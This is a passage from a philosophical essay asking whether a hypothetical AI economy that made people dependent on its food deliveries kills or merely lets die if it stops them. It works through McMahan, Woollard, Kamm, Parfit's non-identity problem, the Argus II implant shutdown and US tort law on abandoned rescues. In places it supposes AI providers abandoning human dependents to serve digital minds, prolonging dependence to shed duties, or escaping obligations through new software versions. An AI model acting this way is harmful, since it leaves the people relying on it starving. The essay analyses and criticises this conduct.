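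Persson and Savulescu also object to the role of ownership in McMahan's account. McMahan wants a neutral test, which does not count an act as letting die on the ground that the act is permissible. Yet he counts aid as in progress if it draws on resources that "properly belong" to the provider, and Persson and Savulescu take this to mean resources the provider may rightfully use. If so, the account is circular. It cannot justify a withdrawal on the ground that it only lets someone die, because that classification already depends on what the provider may rightfully use.

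McMahan replies in *On Harming and Killing* (2005) that owning something does not settle whether one may withdraw it. He tests his view on poverty, where feelings about killing are less likely to interfere. Suppose a poor man tries to grab a wallet holding a million dollars and the owner fights him off. The man would have been rich if the owner had not acted, but the owner still seems only to let him remain poor. Now suppose the man instead gets away with the wallet and lives as a rich man for two years before the owner recovers everything. McMahan accepts that the owner then makes him poor, even though the money was never rightfully his.

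After two years the man holds the money securely enough that he would stay rich even if the owner died. Someone who lives in another person's mansion and drives that person's car may look just as rich, but he still depends on the owner. An owner who stops lending him these things merely lets him be poor. This is true even if stopping is wrong, for instance because the owner promised the borrower's mother another six months of support.

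McMahan makes the same distinction in cases of life and death, correcting his earlier view. If a thief has lived for a long time with someone's stolen kidney, taking it back kills him rather than letting him die, because the kidney has become self-sustaining support, like the seal on the pipe. Most people nevertheless think the owner may take it back.

The mansion and kidney cases give McMahan a good answer to the charge that he simply calls permissible withdrawals letting die. In the mansion case the owner may do wrong by letting the man be poor, and in the kidney case the owner may kill permissibly. But applying his test still sometimes requires knowing who owns what, so it is not entirely free of moral ideas.

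By McMahan's standard, people who live on deliveries are like the guest in the mansion. If the AI economy broke down tomorrow, they would have nothing to eat next month. But they would still have their houses, tools and stored grain, even those the provider gave them. A provider that took back the grain could therefore kill people, while one that only stopped sending more would let them die, subject to the qualification about created threats.

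Ownership can also make McMahan's account too lenient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an innocent man standing on a gallows with a noose around his neck. Someone pulls a lever, the trapdoor opens and he hangs. If that person owns the trapdoor, the man's safety depends on their property, and McMahan's account may imply that the owner merely lets him die, when clearly the owner kills him. A provider therefore cannot clear itself just by pointing out that it owned the support.

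### What people lose and what they have a claim to

Frances Kamm argues that when an agent lets someone die, the victim loses only life that he would have had through the agent's help at that time, and the alternative is to interfere with the agent. Some killings share these features, and she thinks those killings are morally equivalent to letting die.

In the running example, people fall from 100 units to 5 when the provider withdraws, and all 95 units they lose come from its help. They once had 40 units without that help, so 35 of the 95 replace what they used to provide for themselves. This test leaves out that earlier loss because it covers only what people have independently of the provider at the moment of withdrawal, and by that measure the provider seems to take nothing.

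Woollard thinks that whether removing a barrier counts as doing harm or merely allowing it depends on whose barrier it is. In a case she discusses in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* (2019), a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped on a slope, and a parked car will stop it. Bob drives the car away, and the boulder crushes Victor. On her view, Bob does harm if the car is Victor's but merely allows it if the car is his own. If a snake has bitten Bob and he will die unless he drives to hospital at once, Woollard thinks he may take his own car but not Victor's. She adds that allowing harm by driving one's own car away still differs morally from allowing it by doing nothing.

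On Woollard's view, removing a barrier also does harm if the victim has a claim to the barrier that does not rest only on need. Starving people might have such a claim to the provider's food if, for example, there was an agreement that the supplies would continue. Stopping the supplies might then count as doing harm. By contrast, McMahan holds that the promise to the guest's mother can make stopping wrong without turning a case of allowing harm into one of doing harm. If Woollard is right, we may need to know what people are entitled to before we can tell whether the provider harms them or merely allows harm.

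Woollard also counts some absences as part of doing harm, a view that Blair (2015) explains and criticises in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*. On her account, an absence is usually only a background condition, but it can become part of the harmful sequence if it contradicts what people normally take for granted, as when an actor fails to appear and disappoints the audience. Empty shelves would also meet this condition after decades of full ones.

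Blair objects that Woollard's account makes the classification depend too much on what people are used to. If a woman removes the brake cable from her car and a thief dies driving it, she seems to do harm. Yet the account appears to imply that she would merely allow the harm in a town where people often removed their brake cables. Likewise, a perfectly reliable provider would do harm by stopping, while one that often missed deliveries might only allow harm. This distinction makes some sense, because people are more likely to give up their farms for a provider that never fails.

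Helping someone regularly does not by itself make stopping an act of harm. In Warren Quinn's example, a man usually lights his elderly neighbour's furnace, but one day he rushes off to save some friends and the neighbour dies of cold. Woollard agrees that the man merely allows the death. But the neighbour needed help because of his age. The case would look different if the neighbour had once managed the furnace himself, then sold his tools and forgotten how to use them because the man always came.

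Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland add a third category, enabling harm, to doing harm and allowing it. Someone enables harm, for example, by moving a rock that would have stopped a runaway cart before it hit a person. Barry and Øverland think people must sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it, but less than to avoid doing it. In their studies with Matthew Lindauer, people disagreed about how to classify such cases. They were more willing to say that the person who moved the rock did harm if she knew the injury would be severe and could have left the rock alone with little sacrifice. This supports Persson and Savulescu's suspicion that moral judgements influence how people draw the distinction between doing and allowing harm. People who already think a provider is behaving terribly will probably be more willing to say that it kills by withdrawing support.

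### When support creates a new way to die

Persson and Savulescu describe a case, Shock, in which support changes the person who receives it. A machine gives a dying patient regular doses of a drug that might prolong his life. His body adapts so thoroughly that he will quickly die of a kind of shock if the doses stop. The doctors then discover that the drug does not work and that the disease is about to kill him anyway. If they switch off the machine, he dies of shock just when he would otherwise have slipped into a final coma.

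Persson and Savulescu usually distinguish causing a death from killing. When doctors withdraw aid and the patient dies of the original disease, the doctors cause the death but the disease kills him. In the case called Shock, switching off the machine kills the patient because it produces a new cause of death. Yet this seems permissible, since the patient loses no conscious life. They conclude that killing cannot always be harder to justify than letting die.

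They note that Kamm's analysis, in the second volume of *Morality, Mortality*, shows more clearly than McMahan's why this is a killing. Kamm still gives it almost the same moral weight as letting someone die by actively ending aid. This fits her account because the patient loses only what the doctors' help was giving him.

Shock from losing a drug resembles induced dependence because the support creates the vulnerability. A person who had never received the drug could not die from losing it, and a community that had never received free food would not have closed its farms.

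One difference is that the patient's body adapts without his choosing it, whereas the farmers chose to give up their farms, though their children had no say.

Another difference concerns the cause of death. The patient in Shock dies of something new, but people who lose their food supply die of hunger, which people have always faced. A closer medical parallel is long treatment with steroid drugs. The adrenal glands can largely stop making the hormone cortisol while a drug takes its place, and a patient who then suddenly stops the drug may die for lack of cortisol. Everyone needs cortisol, just as everyone needs food, but the patient's inability to make enough of it is new. It would be misleading to say that the patient died only of a natural human need, and misleading in the same way to say that the people died only of hunger.

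The most important difference is that the patient in Shock was about to die anyway, while people who had 40 units a year before the provider came were not dying. Switching off the machine seems harmless because the patient loses nothing, so this difference makes the provider's position worse. Shock may show that some killings are no harder to justify than letting die, but it gives no reason to think the same of withdrawing support from these people.

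### When a different AI system ends the support

The systems that stop the deliveries may not be the ones that started them, since newer systems could have replaced the originals many times. On the simplest version of McMahan's account, a newer system that cut off its predecessor's aid would be killing, because it would be an outsider, like the violinist's enemy.

McMahan avoids this result by allowing one agent to continue another's agency. If the woman cannot reach the switch that disconnects her from the violinist and asks a doctor to press it, the doctor acts for her and so lets the violinist die, as she would have. The same can hold for successive holders of a role. Suppose one doctor puts a patient on life support and goes off shift, and a colleague who takes over the case later decides to disconnect her. If the first doctor would have been letting her die by disconnecting her, the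 second is too, because both act as the physician in charge.

An AI system that takes over the job of supplying people seems to qualify as a successor in this sense, so if it then stopped the deliveries, it would merely let people die, as the original provider would. A rival system that seized the power stations and diverted their output would not be continuing that role, and by McMahan's test it would normally kill. Competing systems within one AI economy are harder to classify, because a system that buys up all the energy used to feed people, by outbidding the system that feeds them, has neither taken over the job nor broken in like the enemy.

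Succession can also count against the newcomer. Suppose the original provider helped to create the danger by driving the farms out of business. A successor may reply that it closed no farms and only inherited a costly programme. McMahan's rule about roles leaves open whether responsibility for a danger passes from one occupant of a role to the next. If the first doctor had accidentally poisoned the patient before putting her on life support, and the second doctor then disconnected her, the first doctor's act, rather than the second's, would turn out to be a killing.

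However, the successor avoids the charge of killing as an outsider only because it counts as continuing the work of the system that first supplied the food. If it inherits that system's standing to stop supplying food, it seems that it should also inherit responsibility for the closed farms. Hospitals and governments do not normally lose their obligations when their staff change. If an AI economy could lose its obligations by installing a new version of its software, it could escape almost any duty it had.

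## Worse off than what? Choosing the comparison

Someone who causes another person's need does not always have a special duty to meet it. In *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan works out when there is such a duty, as part of a discussion of abortion. He asks whether a woman who becomes pregnant through voluntary sex owes the fetus her support because she is partly responsible for its need. Three of his cases bear on induced dependence.

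In the Accidental Nudge, a guest at a party on a dock bumps another guest, who cannot swim, into the water. Everyone there who can swim has a reason to save the man, but the guest who bumped him has an extra one. If the man drowns, the others will only have failed to save him, while this guest will have caused his death.

The guest need not have been careless. McMahan describes a driver whose steering column breaks and whose car then hits a parked vehicle. The driver did nothing wrong but chose to drive knowing that it carries a small risk, and so still owes the owner compensation. A provider could likewise owe something to people who have lost their farms, even if it never meant the farms to close.

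In Harry Silverstein's case Imperfect Drug, a doctor treats an unconscious cellist who is about to die. The only drug that can save him will ruin his kidneys ten years later. She gives it to him, and when his kidneys fail he can survive only by using hers. She knowingly caused this need, but having caused it does not seem to make her owe him the use of her body.

Silverstein's explanation is that the doctor is responsible for the cellist's being alive but not for his need, because she could not have kept him alive without leaving him in need. McMahan disagrees. If a man knows that any child of his will have a short life full of agony, and he conceives one anyway, he is responsible for its agony, although that child could not have existed without it. McMahan thinks the doctor owes nothing extra because the drug gave the cellist ten more years, and so was good for him on balance even if nobody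 helps him now.

Malpractice is the same except that another drug would have cured the cellist without harming his kidneys. This time the doctor does seem to owe him help. The drug she chose was better for him than nothing but worse than the one she should have given him. She therefore has a special reason to make sure he ends up no worse off than the right drug would have left him.

The cases suggest that people who cause someone's need must meet it if their earlier act would otherwise leave that person worse off than some alternative would have. It is hard to decide which alternative to use for the comparison.

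### Whole lives and remaining years

In the running example, 60 years of self-sufficiency at 40 units a year come to 2,400. Someone who has T years of support at 100 units a year and then lives at 5 for the rest of the 60 years gets 100T + 5(60 − T), which is 300 + 95T. The two totals are equal when T is 2,100/95, so the break-even point is about 22 years.

If support ends sooner than that, the provider resembles the guest on the dock. If it ends later, the person has a better life overall than farming would have given them, and the provider starts to resemble the doctor in Imperfect Drug. On this whole-life comparison, a provider that leaves after 23 years does not harm the people who had its support from the start, even though they then face 37 years at 5.

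A different comparison covers only the time after withdrawal. It is between how people live then and how they would be living if the provider had not led them to give up their farms. They would be at 40 units, so they are 35 units worse off in every year they have left.

| Support ends after | Lifetime total | Compared with 60 years of self-sufficiency | Remaining years, compared with 40 a year |
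|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1,250 | −1,150 | −1,750 |
| 30 years | 3,150 | +750 | −1,050 |
| 50 years | 5,050 | +2,650 | −350 |

After 30 years, the whole-life comparison shows a gain of 750, but the comparison at the time of withdrawal shows a loss of 1,050. In Imperfect Drug, by contrast, refusing to help the cellist leaves him no worse off on either comparison. He has gained ten years of life, and without the drug he would be long dead by the time his kidneys fail.

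McMahan's explanation of the case, read literally, depends on whether the earlier act made the person's whole life better on balance. After 22 years, that comparison favours the provider. But the case doesn't support choosing the whole-life comparison over the other, because both clear the doctor.

A case in which the comparisons give different answers is more useful. Suppose a doctor gives a healthy man a drug that makes his next 30 years wonderful and then destroys his kidneys. He has already had more happiness than an ordinary life would have given him, but without the drug he would now be well. If he never knew about the side effect, and the doctor can keep him alive, it is hard to believe that she owes him no more than a stranger would.

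McMahan also notes that the doctor in Imperfect Drug was morally required to give the drug for the cellist's own sake. It would be strange if doing her duty made her liable for further sacrifices. The provider cannot claim that it had a similar duty. It may have had good reasons to offer bread to people living at 40, but they were not dying and it was not rescuing them.

### Can good years pay for bad ones?

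There is some case for counting the good years. The same conduct that closed the farms also gave each person 60 more units a year than farming would have. It seems unfair to count the loss against the provider without crediting it for the gain, just as we wouldn't expect a heart surgeon to compensate a patient for the cut in their chest.

However, the provider cannot use the surgeon's defence that the benefit required the loss. The surgeon cannot reach the heart without cutting, but people could have eaten the provider's bread and still kept some farms going, giving up 2 units a year in the example.

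The good years would count for more if people had known the terms. If the provider had announced at the outset that it would supply everyone for exactly 30 years, a person who accepted, lived in comfort and made no preparations would have little to complain about, much like someone who spends a fixed-term pension without saving. But people who know their income will stop usually save. The farmers in the example ended up at 5 because they did not know when the support would end, or that it would end at all.

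Oddly, offsetting also means that the provider is not allowed to leave after ten years, when many people still remember how to farm and some of the tractors still run, but is allowed to leave after 30, when nobody under 30 has ever sown a field. A provider that wanted to be free of its obligations would therefore have a reason to prolong the dependence until people could not recover from it.

The provider's generosity might still affect how much they have to sacrifice to keep helping. But it does not show that people have lost nothing when they lose their only means of feeding themselves.

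The comparison at the time of withdrawal also has a weakness, because it relies on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a rival AI economy was about to offer the same cheap bread, and would have closed the same farms and left on the same day. Then people would have been at 5 anyway, and the provider seems to have made no difference. Every provider in a competitive economy could make the same argument, and the comparison would then imply that none of them had harmed anyone.

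That conclusion is hard to accept. A thief who steals a bicycle minutes before another thief would have taken it still harms the owner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* notes that cases like this, in which one cause acts before another can, seem to refute the simple view that an act is worse for someone only if they would otherwise have been better off. A sensible comparison would leave out rivals who were waiting to do the same damage. The person at 5 is then worse off than someone whose farm no provider had put out of business.

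### The fallback the provider could have kept

Malpractice suggests a way to avoid choosing between comparing whole lives and comparing remaining years. The baseline there is the life the cellist would have had if the doctor had given him the right drug, not his life without treatment or his life with unlimited help.

For the provider, the equivalent of the right drug might be support together with the shared reserve described earlier. With the reserve, people live at 98 while support lasts and at 40 afterwards, so their lifetime total is 98T + 40(60 − T), or 2,400 + 58T. The total with abrupt withdrawal and no reserve is 300 + 95T, which is lower by 2,100 − 37T.

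After 30 years of support, a person without a reserve has a lifetime total of 3,150, while a person with one has 4,140. Having a reserve is better unless support lasts almost 57 of the 60 years. So if life with a reserve is the right baseline, abrupt withdrawal leaves nearly everyone worse off even on the whole-life comparison, including people who have had decades of support.

This baseline is right only if the provider was required to preserve the reserve. An agent could almost always have done better than it did. Even if the provider could have given people 200 units a year, giving them 100 did not harm them. In Malpractice, McMahan assumes that the doctor ought to have used the better drug, and few people would question this, because doctors have a duty to treat their patients properly. The provider began as a volunteer, so we can't simply assume that it had a similar duty.

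Even if the provider could permissibly have given nothing, it was not free to offer bread on any terms it liked, and it could still be required to give a reserve as well. Being free to refuse help does not make it acceptable to help in a way that puts people in avoidable danger. For example, nobody has to offer a neighbour a lift, but a driver who does offer one must still stop at red lights.

Whether the provider had to preserve a reserve would depend largely on what it knew. A provider that was already planning to leave while the last mills were closing has little excuse. One that honestly expected to supply people forever, and then met an unforeseeable shortage, has a better excuse. But that excuse is weaker than it sounds, because almost any supply can fail and the reserve would have taken only 2 units out of 100. If preserving the farms had taken half the supply, people might reasonably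 have preferred to take the risk.

Who else could have acted also matters. If the provider warned people that it might leave and offered to help maintain the farms, but voters rejected a tax to pay for a reserve, the people would bear much of the responsibility themselves. If the provider instead concealed its plans, or lobbied against the tax because it wanted the farmland, it would be much more like the doctor who chose the wrong drug.

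On this argument, even a provider that should have kept a reserve going does not have to keep people at 100, because with a reserve those people would have had 40 a year once support ended. Courts also have to choose a baseline when they ask whether someone who abandons a rescue has left the victim worse off.

### People born after the farms closed

Suppose the support ends after 50 years, when a girl is ten. She has had ten years at 100 and has 50 years at 5 ahead of her, a total of 1,250, which is far less than the 2,400 she would have had from a lifetime of self-sufficiency. By the whole-life comparison, the provider did not wrong her grandparents, but it does seem to have wronged her.

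But without the AI economy she would probably never have existed. Which child a couple has depends on which sperm meets which egg, and conceiving even moments earlier or later would very probably produce a different child. Almost any large change in how people live therefore changes who is born, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Derek Parfit asked how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. An economy that puts every farmer out of work would change who meets whom, and when they have children, at least as much. If the provider had never come, some other child might have been living at 40 in the girl's village.

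Parfit's best-known example is Depletion. A community uses up its resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries after that. The choice looks wrong, but the people who suffer from it would not have existed if the community had conserved, because different couples would have had different children. As long as their lives are worth living, it is hard to say the choice was bad for them.

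This is the non-identity problem. Most of us believe that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for someone, and that giving someone a life that is flawed but worth living does not make things worse for them if they could not otherwise have existed. Most of us also believe that choices like Depletion are wrong. These beliefs cannot all be true. Some philosophers, such as David Boonin, accept that Depletion is permissible.

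McMahan thinks existing can't be better or worse for someone than never existing, because if they had never existed, there would be nobody to be better or worse off. He asks instead whether causing a person to exist in a dependent state was good or bad for them. He thinks the life of a fetus that never leaves the womb has neutral value, so conceiving it was not bad for it, even if the woman then refuses her support. The girl has had ten good years. If even her years at 5 are worth living, her life is good on the whole, and under McMahan's test the provider has no special duty to feed her on the ground that it caused her need.

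But the non-identity problem applies to the founding of the AI economy, and the provider withdraws its support 50 years later. The girl is ten by then, and she will exist whether or not the next delivery comes. Stopping the deliveries leaves her at 5 instead of 100. McMahan would accept this but add that it gives the provider only the reason to help that anyone else with spare food would have. We still need a reason to think that her need is the provider's responsibility.

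I think the provider's conduct during her lifetime can supply this. When she was a baby, the provider could have helped the village reopen a mill and teach people to farm, without replacing her with somebody else. Even if the work had left her 20 units worse off in each of her first ten years, she would have had ten years at 80 and 50 at 40, a total of 2,800 instead of 1,250. If the provider ought to have done this, her case is like Malpractice, with the comparison starting at her birth. Silverstein's test gives the same result, because she could have existed without needing the provider.

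This argument does not cover everyone. If a baby is born a month before the support ends, no one has time to rebuild a farm between the birth and the end of the support. If people had rebuilt the farms earlier, the baby's parents might have had a different child. To show that the provider harmed or wronged this baby by letting the farms disappear, we need another reply to the non-identity problem.

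#### Harm without being worse off

Some philosophers deny that harming people always means making them worse off than they would have been. Seana Shiffrin imagines a gold bar falling from the sky and hitting someone on the head, which leaves the person richer overall but still harmed by the blow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth Harman holds that an act harms someone if it causes them pain, disease, disability or death, among other bad states, even if it also benefits them. Others propose that bringing someone into existence harms them if their quality of life falls below some normal threshold.

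Hunger would count as harm on any such view, but the objection is that a great deal else would too. Opening a patient's chest to save their life would harm them just as opening it for no reason would, and we would need a further explanation of why only the second is wrong. It is also unclear where to set the threshold, because it is unclear what makes a level of welfare normal. If most people in the world lived on AI support, even a welfare level of 40 might be below normal.

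Matthew Hanser adds that a person, perhaps a child born with a genetic disease, can suffer harm without anyone having harmed them. He suggests that the later generations in Depletion may be different because other people's choice is related in the right way to what those generations suffer. The baby is closer to these generations than to the child with the disease. It goes hungry because the farms are gone and the deliveries have stopped, not because of its biology.

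#### Rights that existence does not cancel

Another reply is that an act can violate someone's rights without leaving them worse off. In James Woodward's example, an airline agent refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of Smith's race. The plane crashes and kills everyone on board. The agent has accidentally saved Smith's life but has still wronged him. David Velleman similarly argues that children have a right to be born into good enough circumstances, and that they do not give up this right by being glad they were born.

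Parfit doubts that an act can wrong someone who does not regret it. If a person is glad to be alive, and could only have been born into their actual circumstances, perhaps they have in effect waived their right. Similarly, an unconscious patient who needs urgent heart surgery has no real complaint against the surgeon who operates without asking.

This may be a good answer to someone who complains that the provider closed the farms before they were born, but it does not answer someone who complains that the deliveries have stopped. The baby can be glad that it exists and still object to starving, because it did not need to starve to exist.

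Another problem with a right not to be born into dependence is that the wrong people may count as violating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an enslaved couple who cannot escape and who have a child, who is born a slave. If everyone has a right not to be born a slave, the couple seem to have violated their child's right, which is very hard to believe. Parents who had children after the last farm closed would likewise seem to have violated their children's right not to be born into dependence.

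Hallie Liberto avoids this by asking whether someone has exploited future people by treating them unfairly compared with people who already exist. The enslaved couple do not exploit their child, although the wider society might. In the running example, the generation that chose not to fund a reserve gained 2 units a year by leaving its grandchildren without a fallback. On Liberto's approach, those grandchildren may have a complaint against their grandparents as well as against the provider.

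#### The community as the victim

Perhaps the complaint belongs to the community. A fishing village or a nation can outlive everyone who belonged to it at a given time. The community that has no farms now is the same one that had them 50 years ago, and it would still exist, with different members, if the provider had never come. So the community can be worse off than it would have been, even if none of its children are.

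The same puzzle arises in debates about compensation for historic injustices such as slavery, because most descendants of the victims would not have been born if the injustice had never happened. It is easier to see how a people that continues across generations could have a claim, since communities own land and make treaties, and a treaty does not lapse when the last person who signed it dies.

The obvious objection is that a community has no feelings and cannot go hungry, so it is unclear why we should care that it is worse off if none of its members is. One answer is that we already treat some goods as belonging to a group over time. A company that poisons a village's only well owes the village a well, regardless of which villagers would have been born if the company had not poisoned it.

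Treating the community as the victim still leaves the question about past benefits. Suppose its population stays constant, and 50 years of support gave it 3,000 more units per member than farming would have. If it loses 35 units per member each year after withdrawal, the losses would take almost 86 years to exceed the gains. If it rebuilt its farms within a few years, the gains would far exceed the losses. Anyone who thinks the provider has wronged the community must still explain why 50 good years do not excuse what comes after them.

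One could also say, without identifying a victim, that closing the farms was wrong because it led to a worse outcome overall. Utilitarians can easily say this about Depletion. But they must also count the digital minds' gains, so an objection to withdrawal that holds despite those gains will probably have to be based on what the provider did to somebody.

### When Second Sight stopped supporting its implants

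Second Sight Medical Products, a California company, left blind people without support for the Argus II, the eye implant it had made for people with retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease that destroys the eye's light-sensitive cells. A camera on a pair of glasses sent video to a small processor, which turned it into a pattern of 60 pixels and passed it to the implant. Users could make out a doorway or the white stripes of a crosswalk.

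*Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (Strickland and Harris, 2022) reports that more than 350 people received the Argus II eye implant. In July 2019 the company wrote to users that it would stop making the device but their support would not change. In March 2020 it ran out of money and laid off most of its staff without telling users. One user, Ross Doerr, found out when he called his therapist, who had just lost her job. Terry Byland, who has an implant in each eye, said his implants still worked but nobody could repair them if they failed.

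In the best-known incident, Barbara Campbell's implant shut down while she was changing trains in the New York subway. This happened in 2013, years before Second Sight collapsed, and many devices went on working after 2020. Second Sight also had a different motive from the provider in the hypothetical case. MedTech Dive reports that the company stopped production for commercial reasons after disappointing sales, and that it later blamed the layoffs on COVID-19 and its failure to raise money. The company has acknowledged that the layoffs made it harder to support existing users.

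Users did get some help afterwards. After Strickland and Harris began their reporting, the company wrote to users about a limited stock of spare glasses and processors. It merged with another firm in 2022, and its implant business became Cortigent. According to an IEEE Spectrum article republished by StatNano (2023), users could expect a steady but dwindling supply of replacement parts and no upgrades. Cortigent's web page *Orion*, about the brain implant it now hopes to sell, describes the Argus II as no longer available. In August 2026 Cortigent's parent company agreed to merge it into ClearOne, a listed company. *Orion Cortical Implant Finds Yet Another Home* (Koff, 2026) reports that auditors had expressed substantial doubt about whether Cortigent could stay in business.

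For most users, losing the implant meant going back to the blindness they would have had without it. The FDA's *Humanitarian Device Exemption (HDE)* (2013), the American regulator's approval record, limits the device to adults who had at most bare light perception in both eyes. Surgeons usually put it in the worse eye. Nobody gave up useful sight to get an Argus II, whereas the farmers gave up a life at 40 and fell to 5. In this respect the users are more like the cellist in Imperfect Drug, who would otherwise have had nothing to lose.

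The contrast is not perfect. Upworthy Science mentions a user named Perk who stopped relying on his guide dog once he had the implant. Someone who lets a guide dog go, or gets out of practice with a cane, has given up part of a fallback, though this is a much smaller loss than giving up a farm and easier to reverse.

An unsupported implant can also leave a person worse off than if they had never had an implant. When Doerr's doctor wanted to check for a brain tumour, Doerr could not find out whether an MRI scan would be safe with metal in his eye. His dentist was afraid to take an X-ray. He would not have faced either problem without the implant. If we compare his situation at the time of withdrawal with never having had the implant, these problems are a clearer harm than the loss of his artificial sight, although the sight probably mattered more to him on most days.

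Many people think companies owe their users support even when the users would lose only the benefit. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* uses the term "deprivation harms" for what patients suffer when a helpful brain implant stops working and their old symptoms return. It also describes a preliminary survey in which 77% of Americans disagreed that trial participants should be solely responsible for maintaining such a device after the trial. The bioethicist Joseph Fins goes further. *The ethics of explantation* reports his argument that researchers and sponsors who implant a device in a trial take on a duty to provide and pay for continuing care.

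Developers interviewed for *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants* disagreed about the lack of support after trials. One described the shock of a paralysed man who had trained for a long time to use a robotic exoskeleton and then had to give it back when the trial ended. Another called the lack of later support a grey area, because researchers repeatedly tell participants that they may not benefit at all, and participants still agree to take part.

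Neither side needs to show that participants lost a fallback. Fins relies on the responsibility researchers take on by operating on someone, and the developer who saw a grey area relies on what they told participants beforehand. Second Sight's users could add that, less than a year before the layoffs, the company had promised in writing to continue its support.

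## What the law says about stopping help that others rely on

Second Sight's users could cite a written promise. Most helpers promise nothing, and the judge-made common law of England and the United States usually lets them stop whenever they like. The main exception is for helpers who have left someone worse off than before, which is close to the complaint against the provider.

### When a volunteer may stop

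American lawyers often start from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a 1965 summary of the case law on civil wrongs. It was published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, so it has no legal force until a court adopts it. Under section 323, people who undertake services that they should recognise as necessary for someone else's protection are liable for physical harm if they fail to take reasonable care and this increases the risk, or if the harm results from the other person's reliance on them. Under section 324, people who take charge of someone helpless are liable if they stop helping and so leave that person worse off than when they took charge. Arizona judges quoted these sections in *Ocotillo West Joint Venture v. Superior Court* (1992). *Cunningham v. Braum's Ice Cream & Dairy Store*, a Kansas case, confirms that section 323 applies even if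 nobody paid for the help.

Under comment (c) on section 323, someone who starts helping for free need not go on indefinitely, or even until they have done all they can. They may stop without justification, even on a whim or because they have come to hate the person they are helping. It would therefore make no difference here whether a provider stopped feeding people out of spite or with the good motive of running digital minds.

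The freedom to stop helping ends if the help has left the other person worse off than before. This can happen because half-finished help has increased the danger, or because the person relied on it and passed up other chances to get help. The helper must then continue only until they can stop without creating an unreasonable risk. Motive may matter again here, because the test is whether a reasonable person would stop, and a reasonable person might have to leave one patient to save five.

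In the running example, people lived at 40 before the provider came and live at 5 after it leaves, so they are in a worse position than before. Nothing in comment (c) lets a helper offset this loss with the good years in between. This favours the comparison at the time of withdrawal over the whole-life comparison, but only weakly, because the drafters had rescues in mind, and a short rescue doesn't include years of benefit that could be counted.

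Section 323 also fits the beginning of the story badly. When the provider first offered bread, the farms were still working, so nobody needed the bread for protection. It became necessary only as the farms closed. The provider could therefore have come under section 323 gradually, without changing what it did.

### The hikers on Humphrey's Peak

In *Miller v. Arnal Corp* (1981), Sandra Day O'Connor, then an Arizona appeal judge, applied comment (c) to a rescue that a ski resort had called off.

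Six hikers were camping on Humphrey's Peak, near Flagstaff, when a storm on the last night of 1972 destroyed much of their shelter. In the morning, four of them went down for help. Clint Miller, who had frostbite, stayed behind with Allison Clay. The four reached a resort lodge at about 1:45 p.m., where Danny Rich of the ski patrol began gathering volunteers and called the county's search and rescue unit.

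Rich needed the chairlift, which was shut because of the wind. The resort's mountain manager, Dave Kuntzleman, refused to start it. He thought the cable might come off, and he wanted the patrol to stay and protect the skiers, although he knew that the hikers might die if they spent another night on the mountain. The county team arrived at about 5:30 and reached the hikers early the next morning. Clay had frozen to death, and Miller lost all his toes, parts of both feet and the fingers of his right hand.

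Miller sued the company that owned the resort, and the jury found for the company. On appeal he argued that he had lost his chance of rescue by the ski patrol. O'Connor and her colleagues replied that neither Miller nor his friends had chosen the patrol over any other rescuer. Rich had called the county almost at once, and the resort had not delayed the county's team. If Rich had told the friends they didn't need to call anyone else, and they had believed him, Miller would have had a much better case.

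Miller also asked the court to settle a question that the Restatement's drafters had left open in comment (e). Suppose someone throws a rope to a drowning man, pulls him halfway to shore, and then unreasonably lets go. Nobody else could have helped, so the man is no worse off than before. The drafters thought a court might hold the rope-thrower liable, but they knew of no clear authority. Miller wanted the court to go further and rule that nobody may abandon a rescue, however little they have done, if this leaves an unreasonable risk of serious harm, but the court refused.

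The refusal in Miller's case is easier to defend than dropping the rope. The patrol had not set out, and Kuntzleman had some reason to keep it back. McMahan's swimmer also has a reason, because the panicking man is dragging him under. Someone who drops a rope without such a reason lets a man die to save himself a few minutes' effort.

### People who never had an alternative

O'Connor took her account of reliance from an earlier Arizona case, *Barnum v. Rural Fire Protection Co.* The judges there treated reliance as a voluntary choice by the person harmed, who must have had alternatives to choose from. This requirement makes sense in a mountain rescue, because if only the patrol could have come, Miller would have lost nothing by waiting for it.

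The definition works badly when dependence lasts for generations. A farmer who sells his tractor because bread is free has relied on the provider, since he chose between alternatives. Strictly, comment (c) is about giving up other people's help rather than one's own means, but a court would have little reason to insist on the difference. The farmer's granddaughter, born after the farms closed, is so completely dependent that she has never had a choice to make, so she seems to fall outside the rule. She also can't easily show that she is worse off than before the help began, because she has had it since birth.

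She might still have a claim. In *Miller*, the trial judge told the jurors to consider reliance by people acting on the plaintiff's behalf as well as by the plaintiff. Parents who sell a farm act for their children too, at least for those already born. Comment (c) also covers help that increases the danger, and that part does not require anyone to have made a choice. But a court would have to compare her life with life in a village that still had farms, and the provider's lawyers could argue that she would not have existed in that village.

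The definition in *Barnum* treats people who have no alternative because of bad luck the same as people who have none because of what the helper did earlier. This is probably because few rescues last long enough for the difference to matter.

### Choosing a baseline for negligence

English courts also generally hold people liable for carelessly injuring others but not for failing to help them. In *Rationalising Omissions Liability in Negligence*, Steel (2019) argues that the difference between acts and omissions is only a rough guide to this rule, and looks for a better one. In the paper's Cancellation example, a donor makes regular payments to a brilliant brain surgeon. The donor misreads a newspaper article as saying the surgeon has been negligent, and tells the bank to stop paying. A patient then dies whom the surgeon would have saved had the payments continued. Cancelling the payments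 is a careless act, but Steel thinks it very unlikely that the donor owed the patient a duty of care.

Leaving the patient no worse off than if the donor had never existed is not enough to free the donor from liability. The same comparison would excuse someone who saved your life last year and ran you over today, because without them you would already be dead. Comparing the patient's position with the one the patient is entitled to would be circular, because the rule is supposed to help settle what people are entitled to.

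Steel proposes that people are generally liable only for damage that the victim would not have suffered if the defendant's body and resources had been absent when the careless conduct occurred. Under this test, a donor is generally not liable for the death of a patient who would have died anyway without the donor's money. A careless driver can be liable for running you over, because you would not have been hit if the car had been absent, and any help the driver gave you last year makes no difference.

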